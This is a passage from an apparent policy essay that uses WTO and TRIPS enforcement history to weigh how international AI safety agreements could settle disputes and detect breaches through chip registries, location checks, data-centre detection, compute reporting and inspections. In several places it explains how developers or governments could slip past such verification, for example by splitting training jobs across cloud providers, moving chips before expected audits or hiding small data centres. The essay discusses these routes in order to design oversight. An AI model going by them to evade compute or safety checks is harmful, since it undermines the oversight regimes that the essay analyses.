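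National laws could give AI developers a reason to support international rules, because a developer that must pay for tests and audits at home gains if foreign competitors have to do the same. DuPont, a member of the Intellectual Property Committee, made a similar shift over CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It was the largest producer of CFCs and had long resisted controls on them. In September 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, partly because it expected regulation in the United States and did not want to face it alone. It also had good prospects of selling substitutes. Laws in California, New York and the EU might push AI developers in the same direction, though a developer that expects to defeat those laws has no such incentive.

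Companies that use AI are another possible source of support. A bank or hospital would benefit if developers tested their models properly, and an insurer would have fewer claims to pay. Their interest is closer to the copyright companies', since the rules would bind someone else and save them money. But poorly tested AI is only one of their many concerns, whereas piracy threatened a film studio's main business.

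AI developers do want one kind of rule that resembles TRIPS. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model, Claude, and training their own models on them. Training on another model's answers, called distillation, lets a developer copy some of that model's abilities without paying for the original research. A treaty against unauthorized distillation would restrain foreign imitators and protect American revenue, much as TRIPS did.

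Negotiators could use that interest to build a package, though this is an extrapolation from TRIPS, not an existing proposal. Developers would accept safety tests in return for international protection against copying. This might win over some American companies, but China would have to accept both the tests and a restriction on its own developers. It would need a concession in return, as India and Brazil did when they accepted TRIPS alongside the agreements on textiles and agriculture.

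## Settling disputes and imposing penalties

A bargain across several subjects, like the one behind TRIPS, lasts only if members can respond when one of them fails to keep its part. Under the Berne Convention, members can take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but none has. The remedy would have been weak, because only the UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments and five countries have a veto there. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to obey a judgment in favour of Nicaragua.

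The WTO's procedure binds every member and sets deadlines. A government that believes another has broken TRIPS first asks for consultations. If these fail, it can demand a panel, usually of three trade specialists, which rules on the complaint. Either side can appeal on points of law. A government that loses gets a "reasonable period of time" to change its law. If it does nothing and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask permission to retaliate by suspending trade benefits or other obligations it owes the loser. Arbitrators settle any dispute about the amount of retaliation.

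Under the old GATT, members adopted panel reports by consensus, so the loser could block a ruling against it. Under the WTO, members adopt a report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. They create panels and authorize retaliation by the same rule.

The table compares the official time limits with the course of DS160, a European complaint about American copyright law.

| Stage | Time the rules allow | DS160 |
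|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days before the complainant can ask for a panel | 4 months, from January 1999 |
| Panel | 9 months at most | 13 months, to June 2000 |
| Appeal | 60 to 90 days | No appeal |
| Time to comply | Normally up to 15 months | 17 months, to December 2001 |
| Arbitration over retaliation | 60 days | Began in January 2002, suspended in February |

Panels now commonly take well over a year, and the winner of a hard-fought case may wait five years or more for permission to retaliate.

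### Music in bars and shops

A 1998 US law let some bars, restaurants and shops play the radio or television for their customers without paying royalties to songwriters and music publishers, according to *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*, a case summary from the office of the US Trade Representative. Restaurants and bars of up to 3,750 square feet qualified automatically, as did shops of up to 2,000 square feet. Larger premises qualified if they used only a few loudspeakers and screens.

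The panel, whose members included India's former TRIPS negotiator A. V. Ganesan, applied the three-step test. The size limits alone exempted 70 per cent of American eating places, 73 per cent of bars and 45 per cent of shops, so the panel did not accept that the exemption was confined to "certain special cases". The exemption also failed the other two steps. An older, narrower exemption for premises using an ordinary home radio or television passed all three.

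The two governments then asked arbitrators to calculate what the breach cost European copyright owners. The award, WTO's *United States – Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act* (2001), started from the royalties that the American collecting organizations ASCAP and BMI paid to Europeans between 1996 and 1998. About 18 per cent came from a category that included bars and shops but excluded broadcasters and concerts. The arbitrators accepted an American estimate that half of this share came from eating places, bars and shops. Removing payments for music from sources such as CDs left $1.55 million a year. The arbitrators estimated that 58.5 per cent of the premises were exempt, which reduced the loss to $0.91 million. Adjusting for the growth of the American economy since 1997 raised it to $1.1 million, or €1,219,900, a year.

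Grossman and Mavroidis (2003) explain in *Would've or Should've* that the European side had asked for much more, namely all the royalties that smaller bars and restaurants would have owed if every one had held a licence. The arbitrators counted only the licences that ASCAP and BMI had actually sold. Many bars had never bought one, and this non-payment before 1998 reduced the award for the breach.

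The arbitrators also had trouble getting evidence. They could ask ASCAP and BMI for figures but could not compel them to answer. BMI first attached conditions that would have let its lawyers check the award before publication, and ASCAP replied nearly three weeks late. The arbitrators decided without either set of figures.

Congress had not changed the law when the deadline passed in December 2001. The EU asked for permission to retaliate by charging American copyright owners a special fee when they asked European customs officers to stop pirated goods. In June 2003 the two sides announced a temporary settlement instead. The United States paid $3.3 million of taxpayers' money into a fund for European songwriters' organizations, and the bars kept their exemption. The payment covered the three years to December 2004 at the arbitrators' rate.

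The law remains in force, and the two governments never replaced the temporary settlement. American officials again promised to confer with Congress and the EU (USTR, *Statements by the United States*, 2025). Twenty-six years after the panel ruled, the EU replied to a later report, "We would like to resolve this case as soon as possible" (EEAS, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026).

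DS160 is an extreme case, partly because so little money was at stake. India changed its patent rules in 1999 after losing to the United States, and Canada lengthened the term of its older patents in 2001. Neither country waited for retaliation. But the United States has been slow to comply in more than one TRIPS case. According to IP-Watch's *US Again Target of Complaints of Persistent Non-Compliance at WTO DSB* (2015), Cuba, China and the EU were still complaining in 2015 about an American law on a rum trademark, 13 years after the United States lost the case at the WTO.

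### What the United States could not prove against China

The United States filed DS362 against China in April 2007. Its most important claim concerned criminal law. TRIPS requires criminal penalties for deliberate copyright piracy "on a commercial scale". According to Mondaq (2008), China prosecuted sellers of pirated discs only if they had more than 500. The United States argued that this threshold let commercial pirates avoid prosecution by keeping their stocks just below it.

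The panel reasoned that commercial scale depends on the product and the market. Five hundred discs might be a large business in one place but not in another, so the United States had to show what was normal for particular products in China, and it had not done so. FreightWaves' *WTO sides with U.S. on China IPR deficiencies* reported that the panel needed more evidence before it could conclude that the thresholds put commercial-scale piracy beyond prosecution.

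The other two claims succeeded at least in part, according to the American Society of International Law's *WTO Panel Report on Consistency of Chinese Intellectual Property Standards*. China had denied copyright protection to works that its censors had not approved, and the panel found that this broke the Berne rules incorporated in TRIPS. The panel also objected to customs auctions of counterfeit goods from which officials had only removed the false trademark. China emphasized that the panel had found no fault with its system of criminal enforcement, IP-Watch's *Parties Accept WTO Dispute Settlement Report on China IP Protection* (2009) reported. A government can present such a result at home as proof that its system is lawful, even though it shows only that the complainant failed to prove a violation.

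The threat of a case may have achieved more than the ruling on thresholds. In USTR's *United States Wins WTO Dispute Over Deficiencies*, American officials said the prospect of a complaint helped persuade China to halve its copyright threshold just before they filed. They had an interest in claiming this, but the timing supports them.

Any standard as vague as "commercial scale" would cause the same problem in an AI agreement. If the agreement required governments to penalize developers who release models with serious risks, a complainant would have to prove what counts as serious. Most of the evidence would be in the other country, held by companies that might be no more helpful than ASCAP and BMI were.

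### Suspending copyright as a penalty

If a country that wins a WTO case retaliates, it must normally do so in the same area of trade as the breach. It may retaliate under another agreement only if retaliating closer to the breach would be impracticable or ineffective and the circumstances are serious enough. This cross-retaliation lets a country that wins a case about farming, for example, stop protecting the loser's patents and copyrights. It appeals to smaller economies because tariffs raise the price of imports for their own people, whereas suspending copyright can make films and software cheaper.

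Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, licensed online casinos with many American customers. In 2003 it complained that American restrictions on remote gambling broke a commitment on trade in services. It won in part in 2005, and in 2007 a second panel found that the United States had not complied. Antigua then claimed $3.4 billion a year. The arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, which Antigua could collect by suspending its intellectual property obligations to the United States.

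WTO members authorized the suspension in January 2013. Antigua's government discussed a website that would sell American films and music without paying the owners, but never opened it. The United States decided to withdraw its gambling commitment and negotiated compensation with other WTO members. Those agreements cannot take effect until the United States settles with Antigua, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement*.

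Brazil did better with its 2002 challenge to American cotton subsidies and export loan guarantees. In 2009 the arbitrators set a formula that allowed Brazil about $829 million of retaliation in 2010, of which it could apply about $238 million to intellectual property and services. In March 2010 Brazil published a list of about a hundred American goods, including cars and wheat, that would face higher tariffs. It then published proposals for suspending patents and copyrights.

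The United States offered a deal the following month, before the tariffs began. It would pay $147.3 million a year to support Brazil's cotton industry until Congress rewrote the farm law. The payments stopped in 2013. In October 2014, after a new farm law had changed the cotton programmes, the United States made a final payment of $300 million and Brazil dropped the case.

The difference in size explains much of this. Brazil's permitted retaliation was about forty times Antigua's, and it would have hit American exporters and drug companies that could press Congress for a settlement. Antigua bought too little from the United States to create such a lobby.

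Antigua would also have struggled to use its permission. The suspension applied only in Antigua, so copies sold to customers in Europe would still have infringed copyright there. The United States warned that government-authorized piracy would make Antigua less attractive to investors, and the island's economy depends heavily on American tourists.

It is hard to say how much the threat to patents added in the cotton case, since the tariffs were worth more than twice as much. Even Brazil got money well before the law changed. In both the cotton and music cases, the United States found it easier to pay the foreign victims than to confront a domestic industry.

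### Claims of national security

Article 73 of TRIPS lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials, trade in arms or military supplies, or a war or other emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each country alone decides whether the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia disagreed, ruling that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the action is plausibly connected to it.

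*Saudi Arabia – Measures concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (DS567) applied that approach to copyright. Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar in June 2017. A pirate service called beoutQ then began retransmitting sports broadcasts from the Qatari company beIN and selling decoder boxes in Saudi Arabia. Saudi authorities did not prosecute it, and other Saudi measures kept beIN from hiring local lawyers to sue.

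In June 2020 the panel found that Saudi Arabia had broken TRIPS both by stopping Saudi lawyers from working for a Qatari company and by refusing to prosecute beoutQ, but that the security exception covered only the first. Saudi Arabia had ended almost all dealings with Qataris because of the emergency, and stopping the lawyers was a plausible part of that policy. The panel found no such connection for the refusal to prosecute, because the authorities could have prosecuted beoutQ without dealing with any Qatari, and the piracy also harmed football organizations in other countries.

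The ruling shows that a panel can examine a security claim without second-guessing a country's whole foreign policy. It never became binding, though, because Saudi Arabia appealed when nobody was left to hear appeals. The two governments restored relations in January 2021 and ended the case in April 2022.

Larger powers have gone further. When several WTO members challenged American tariffs on steel and aluminium, the United States defended the tariffs on national security grounds instead of trying to show that they complied with the ordinary rules. A panel rejected that defence in December 2022, but the United States kept the tariffs. Abbott observes that the WTO's rules are not particularly relevant if a member can escape them just by mentioning security.

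The EU, one of the procedure's strongest supporters, also relies on the exception. In July 2026 it said it had in effect suspended its WTO obligations towards Russia because of the war against Ukraine. It had refused Russia's request for consultations on the EU's carbon border charge, and it objected to a panel.

### Appeals with nobody to hear them

The WTO's Appellate Body had seven members, and three of them sat on each appeal. The United States blocked new appointments until, on 11 December 2019, only one member remained. The WTO cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a country that loses can now block the report indefinitely by appealing, just as it could veto one under the GATT.

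The United States objects that the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members had never accepted. At a meeting in November 2026, the United States cited 56 examples between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's vacancies, and the United States refused again.

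The meeting also covered Section 301, which developing countries had hoped the WTO would restrain. Brazil wanted a panel on two sets of American duties under that law, of 25 and 12.5 per cent. The United States objected, but it can delay a panel only once. If it loses, it can appeal.

Since 2020 some members have used a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its participants, including the EU, China and Japan, agree in advance to take appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. The United States has not joined.

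The arrangement produced its first TRIPS award in July 2025, almost three and a half years after the EU filed its complaint against China in February 2022. Chinese courts had ordered owners of patents on mobile phone standards not to pursue their claims in foreign courts, and had threatened heavy daily fines if they disobeyed. A panel mostly sided with China, but the arbitrators reversed its main finding. They reasoned that a member's duty to give effect to TRIPS at home implies a duty not to frustrate the protection other members provide in their own territories. They gave China 90 days to comply.

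The award shows that two large economies can still get a binding decision in a dispute. It also renewed the quarrel that brought down the Appellate Body. In their December 2025 statements, American officials quoted a participant in the arrangement who accused the arbitrators of replacing the treaty's plain text with a "corollary" theory. A tribunal for frontier AI would face this accusation often, because negotiators could not foresee every technique a developer might use. Interpreting the text broadly would keep it useful, but the tribunal might lose a powerful member's support.

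### Complaints without a breach

WTO members can sometimes bring a complaint even though nobody has broken a rule. In a non-violation complaint, a government argues that another's lawful measure has taken away a benefit it could reasonably expect from the agreement. For example, a country might promise to cut its tariff on imported cars and then give domestic carmakers a subsidy that cancels out the advantage to foreign carmakers. A rarer type, the situation complaint, does not require a specific measure.

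It is hard to say what benefit a country can expect from minimum standards, so negotiators excluded non-violation and situation complaints from TRIPS for five years. Ministers extended this moratorium repeatedly. It lapsed on 30 March 2026, when a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended without agreement.

*The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose* (Kilic, 2026) describes how governments had long traded the moratorium on non-violation complaints under TRIPS for one on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Developing countries wanted the complaints moratorium, and the United States wanted the customs one. Both lapsed in Yaoundé. Linking them had helped preserve each for years, but it also meant that a disagreement over one could end the other.

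Lawyers disagree about whether the end of the moratorium allows WTO members to file non-violation complaints. The United States and Switzerland have long maintained that it would. South Centre, an organization of developing countries, argues in *Pending the Moratorium* (2026) that Article 64 of TRIPS first requires ministers to agree on the scope of such complaints, and that failing to extend a moratorium is not an agreement. In *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* (2026), Gervais thinks members can now file complaints but would find them very difficult to win. Complaints would most likely concern a country's enforcement duties. Gervais expects governments to use the threat of a complaint mainly as leverage in bilateral talks.

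Members do not appear to have restored the moratorium. Several asked for its revival at the TRIPS Council in April 2026, according to the WTO's *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026). The WTO's General Council could restore it, but the council made no concrete decisions at its October meeting, Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported. Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) attributes the lack of progress across the WTO to governments' preoccupation with wars, energy prices and changing tariffs.

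AI companies have a stake in the outcome. Kilic's *The TRIPS NVC Moratorium Lapsed. That's the Real Story* (2026) warns that governments could challenge copyright exceptions that allow AI training by arguing that they frustrate copyright owners' commercial expectations. Kilic does not think such a case is imminent or sure to succeed. Gervais also points out an obstacle: the United States and Switzerland, the main supporters of these complaints, have said that the complaints cannot be used against measures covered by a TRIPS exception.

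Non-violation complaints have some appeal for a safety agreement, because a government could obey all the written rules on testing and still subsidize a way around them. Such a complaint would let the other governments object. But broader grounds for complaint make it harder for a government to know what it has promised.

### Whether the standards can outlast the court

Abbott accepts that the attempt to govern trade through a powerful court has failed, but argues that TRIPS standards will survive that failure. Countries have written them into national laws, which are slow and difficult to change. Other trade agreements repeat them, including the US-Mexico-Canada and Canada-EU agreements. Governments and companies now treat them as normal, much as merchants once followed shared customs that no single state had enacted. Abbott calls the result a kind of common law. Countries that invest heavily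 in technology will also keep wanting protection for it, whatever happens at the WTO.

Notifications to the TRIPS Council are limited evidence of whether countries protect intellectual property, because they measure how well governments report their laws. A country can fail to report its laws and still protect books for the author's life plus 50 years. Abbott cites 116 notifications of laws and regulations in 2024. According to the WTO's April 2026 account, the 2025 total was below the 20-year average, and 39 per cent of developing members had submitted none since 2010.

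Countries have not generally lowered their intellectual property protection since appeals stopped working. The clearest exceptions have been aimed at adversaries. In March 2022 Russia set compensation at zero for government-authorized use of patents whose owners came from "unfriendly" countries. In June 2024 the EU barred its intellectual property offices from accepting new applications from Russian nationals.

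Abbott anticipated something similar, giving the example of an American government cancelling Chinese companies' patents, and judged that the common standards could survive it. They probably could, but national treatment and the most-favoured-nation rule are also standards, and they weaken each time a government stops applying them to a rival.

Breaches also persist because national law is slow to change. Congress has kept the music exemption for 28 years because changing the law would upset people who benefit from it. Other legislatures have kept copyright terms of life plus 50 years for much the same reason.

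Countries can still face penalties without the court. The trade agreement that the United States and Malaysia signed in October 2025 obliges Malaysia to enforce copyright but sets up no tribunal. Abbott explains that a party that sees a breach can act under its own domestic law, and that either party can leave on 180 days' notice. Malaysia therefore still faces the threat of American tariffs. Such threats have continued since 2019, so experience since then cannot show how well countries would follow TRIPS standards if nobody enforced them.

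Abbott gave the example of a charge on patent owners' revenue, which the US commerce secretary had suggested. Abbott noted that TRIPS contains almost nothing about such a tax and that non-violation complaints were not available against it. On the reading that the United States itself has promoted, those complaints have been available since March 2026.

A publisher can sue a pirate in a national court without asking any government to start a trade dispute, and thousands do so every year. AI safety rules would lack this advantage, because no one owns the public's interest in properly tested models the way a publisher owns a copyright. For safety standards to remain enforceable after an international tribunal failed, national laws would have to let a regulator, or perhaps the public, go to court. Those laws would need to be in place before the tribunal failed, and TRIPS had been in force for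 almost 25 years when the WTO's appeals tribunal stopped working.

### Rulings on frontier AI

A WTO complainant must usually wait 60 days before it can request a panel. Developers might now need less time than that to cross Pachocki's range for transformative capabilities. A tribunal that took three years would rule on a model its developer had long since replaced.

The WTO has no procedure for ordering a government to suspend a disputed measure while a case is pending, but TRIPS requires each member to give its own courts the power to issue such interim orders against suspected copyright infringers. An AI agreement could apply the same idea to states. On credible evidence of danger, a tribunal could order a short pause in the release or training of one model, and the complaining government would pay for the delay if its complaint proved wrong. This proposal extrapolates from copyright enforcement,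 and its weakness is that a government racing a rival may ignore the order.

Penalties would need a different basis as well. In the earlier example of trade linkage, a country was better off complying when its gain *g* from a breach was no more than about 0.66 of the penalty *c*, after allowing for delay and the chance of escaping detection. WTO rules normally cap *c* at the harm to the complainant, *h*, so the condition becomes

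*g* ≤ 0.66 *h*.

A country that gains $100 million a year from a breach then has reason to avoid it only if the complainant loses at least $152 million a year. With an untested AI model, the complainant's loss, *h*, may be zero until something goes wrong, and no tariff could repair the damage from a catastrophe.

Trade law lets arbitrators set retaliation against banned export subsidies by the size of the subsidy instead of the harm. In 2002 they allowed the EU to retaliate by $4 billion a year against an American tax break for exporters. The EU began raising tariffs in March 2004, and Congress repealed the tax break that October. Strong states can absorb a penalty of $1 million or $21 million, but they sometimes give way to a large one. An AI agreement could follow this precedent and base penalties on what a developer spent on training a model or earned from it. Only a few members have markets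 big enough to impose such a penalty alone, so smaller members would have to act together.

Security claims are the most serious obstacle. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use frontier models, and the US and Chinese governments both regard leadership in AI as a security interest. Under an exception worded like Article 73, a government could argue that the same model serves its armed forces, or that rivalry with another power amounts to an emergency. It could also withhold evidence, since the article lets members keep back information if they consider its disclosure contrary to their essential security. The Saudi ruling offers a partial answer, because the panel required a plausible link between each measure and the emergency. That requirement works against a measure such as failing to prosecute people who pirate football broadcasts, but skipping a safety test to stay ahead of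 a military rival has an obvious link to security and would probably qualify for the exception.

Arms control treaties handle the problem differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general security exception. A member that believes extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests can withdraw on 90 days' notice, and must explain why. An AI agreement with the same rule would let a government put its security first only by openly withdrawing. The other members would have three months to respond, instead of learning from a tribunal years later that a breach had been lawful.

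## Detecting breaches of copyright and AI agreements

Governments can respond only to breaches they know about. Copyright breaches are comparatively easy to find because the laws and most pirated copies are public.

Article 63 of TRIPS requires members to publish their intellectual property laws and report them to the TRIPS Council. Members must also publish final court decisions of general application, according to the text in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement*. Members had notified 6,332 items by the end of 2025, but many do not keep their entries up to date, according to the TRIPS Council's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026). Only 18 members sent any notifications in 2025, and 67 members outside the least-developed group have sent none since 2020. These gaps are less serious than they look because a publisher's lawyer can usually read a foreign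 statute without help from the WTO.

Pirates need customers, so they find it hard to hide. Anyone who bought a decoder box for the pirate service beoutQ could see that it showed matches from the broadcaster beIN. Music and film companies also use software that compares online uploads with digital fingerprints of their own works. They pay for these searches to protect their income, and governments get much of the evidence free.

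The International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), an American coalition, estimated its members' piracy losses in 1985 and still files evidence every year for Special 301, the US review of other countries' intellectual property protection. IIPA's *Special 301 Report* (2026) calls the review "a full-time process" for copyright industries, which work with local companies, officials and American embassies in scores of countries. USTR's *2026 Special 301 Report* (2026) acknowledges receiving substantial information from embassies, government agencies and interested parties.

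In January 2026, IIPA (2026) asked the US Trade Representative (USTR) to put eight countries on its priority watch list: Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and Vietnam. In April, USTR put five of them on that list, along with Venezuela, and put Mexico on the lower watch list, according to World Trade Scanner's *USTR Releases 2026 Special 301 Report on Intellectual Property Protection and Enforcement* (2026). USTR (2026) named Vietnam a priority foreign country, the most serious label. The overlap does not prove that officials followed the industry's advice, because both may have been looking at the same piracy.

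### Good laws and weak enforcement

A government's notification of a copyright law is poor evidence that it enforces the law. China joined Berne in 1992, but the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, estimated that 92 per cent of the software installed on Chinese computers in 2003 was unlicensed. The group had an interest in a high figure, but even half that rate would have meant that the law was not working. WTO members are supposed to name officials whom other governments can contact about pirated goods. According to the TRIPS Council report, 48 per cent of members have not updated these contacts since 2010.

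Industry complaints help to fill the gap, because a film company notices when the police ignore a market stall selling pirated films. But they also reflect what the industry wants. In 2019 IIPA asked the US government to review South Africa's tariff preferences, partly because a South African bill would have introduced fair use, the open standard that American courts apply. IIPA argued that South Africa lacked the long line of court decisions that makes American fair use predictable. IIPA (2026) praised the US government's latest report for supporting freedom of contract, which concerns licensing terms more than piracy. Blind readers have no lobby of similar size to complain when they cannot get the accessible copies that the Marrakesh Treaty is meant to provide.

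An AI agreement that relied on complaints would probably have the same bias. Developers would watch their commercial rivals closely but would have little reason to report a dangerous practice they all shared.

### Breaches that leave no victim

A developer may skip a required safety test and release a model without visible harm. A government may secretly train a model for its armed forces and never release it. Nobody loses royalties in either case, and the evidence stays in the developer's logs and data centres.

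Copyright holders face a smaller version of this problem. A company that uses unlicensed software in its own offices doesn't sell the copies to the public, so the infringement is hard to detect from outside. The Business Software Alliance has therefore offered employees cash rewards for reporting their employers.

Arms inspectors could sometimes check compliance with an instrument, but no comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads.

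Most proposals concentrate on AI chips because inspectors can count them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into finding existing hidden chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that supervised chips are used within the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, so they may not reflect progress that chipmakers or intelligence agencies have made in secret.

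### Counting and locating chips

A chip registry would track each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal and show how many each owner has. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. Ansari rates registries as near-term.

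A registry would miss older chips unless their owners declared them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Epoch's survey of large data centres located only 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

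Location checks would show whether a chip is where its owner claims. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the time *t* between the two. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A chip in Beijing cannot answer a server in Singapore, about 4,500 kilometres away, in less than 30 milliseconds. Delaying the reply only makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in a device nearer the server.

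Ansari rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen servers could run it for under $1 million over several years. The method locates chips but does not show what they are computing.

American politics may decide how soon chips have this feature. The Chip Security Act, a bill against chip smuggling to China, would require location signals, inspections or company declarations for exported chips. In November 2026 senators were considering it, among other bills, for the annual defence act. The chip industry's association had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*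 (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would let officials choose "periodic" audits instead of location signals. The blogger Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company could move smuggled chips before an inspection it expected.

### Finding hidden data centres

National intelligence agencies could look for undeclared facilities without the host's permission. Arms control treaties from the 1970s onwards allowed each side to watch the other by satellite and prohibited interference, and an AI agreement could copy that rule. Satellites can pick out a large data centre mainly by its cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the facility shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip:

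| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Known data centres worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

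An automated classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that. This was a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the analysis assumed that nobody was trying to hide data centres. If operators did try, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

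Electricity records are a second clue, because AI data centres use power steadily day and night. But aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines use power this way too, and the United States alone has at least 137 such mines.

Small sites can still do a lot of computing. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 1,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in under ten months. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set strict limits on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A hundred chips in a shipping container could reach the lowest of these limits in the same time.

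Intelligence is also hard to use openly. A government may be confident of a breach but unwilling to reveal how it knows, so other members without satellites or spies would have to take its word. Copyright owners rarely have this problem, because they can produce the pirated copy.

### Records of what chips do

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much data passes between the chips. Regular reports based on these records would reveal large training runs on rented chips, and Ansari judges that such reporting could be deployed now. In one set of tests, software identified AI training from such data with 95 per cent accuracy, but no one has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

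The reports would miss chips that a developer owns and runs itself. A customer could also split a job among several cloud companies. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which could in theory have been split into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. Ansari adds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom each lack an independent technical way to check the computing totals that developers report.

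Hardware could make those reports harder to falsify. One proposal is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts operations. Another is for the developer to save copies of the model at intervals during training, with a record of the data used. Inspectors would then rerun a small random sample of segments of the training on computers that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. If 5 per cent of the segments were false, a check of 60 random segments would have a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, of exposing at least one false segment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a whole cluster, which would provide the raw evidence for such checks.

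These methods would show how much computing a declared run used and whether the developer described the run truthfully, but they would miss a run on undeclared chips. They are also far from ready. Ansari places on-chip meters and proofs of training in the research category, and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely, or five and a half to eight years in total.

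Ansari's main finding is that the hardware a treaty most needs is also the least mature. However, Ansari also considers power monitoring, chip registries and inspections well suited to a treaty, and all three are ready or nearly ready.

A government with a specialized laboratory could tamper with any meter. Ansari argues that meters don't need to withstand this, because altering thousands of chips one by one is impractical and inspectors could find traces of the tampering. A hidden flaw that a government inserts at the factory is a more serious danger, because it could affect a whole production run.

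### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, compare them with the registry and read the logs. Such inspections face no technological barrier, but they require many trained people and cover only the data centres that inspectors know about.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements, and two of its cases show how much detection can depend on informants. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme from 1973 to 1991 with more than 50,000 employees. It had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which provides for no inspections, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme from scientists who defected in 1989 and 1992. Iran had accepted nuclear inspections, but an opposition group exposed its secret programme in 2002, and inspectors then found violations. Inspection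 worked well for confirming a tip, and it would probably do the same for AI.

A right to inspect can also go unused. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a search of any site in another member country on as little as 12 hours' notice, and the host cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever done so. Governments may fear being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, or that the other country will demand a search in return. AI inspections would seem less like accusations if they were frequent and routine.

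Inspections also depend on the wider relationship between governments. Russia stopped American visits under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to check.

Whistleblowers could reveal what satellites and meters would miss, such as a skipped safety test or a falsified result. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year. Scher suggests copying the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants from authoritarian countries might also need asylum for themselves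 and their families.

This method would miss projects whose staff are loyal, frightened or very few. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a breach.

Resident auditors could look for skipped tests without waiting for an informant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for high-risk AI developers. The voluntary pact that American AI companies signed with President Trump in September includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Audits that companies can decline would give other countries little assurance, but auditors would gain practice.

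*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a named test on a particular version of a model and recorded the result, but not that the model is safe in general.

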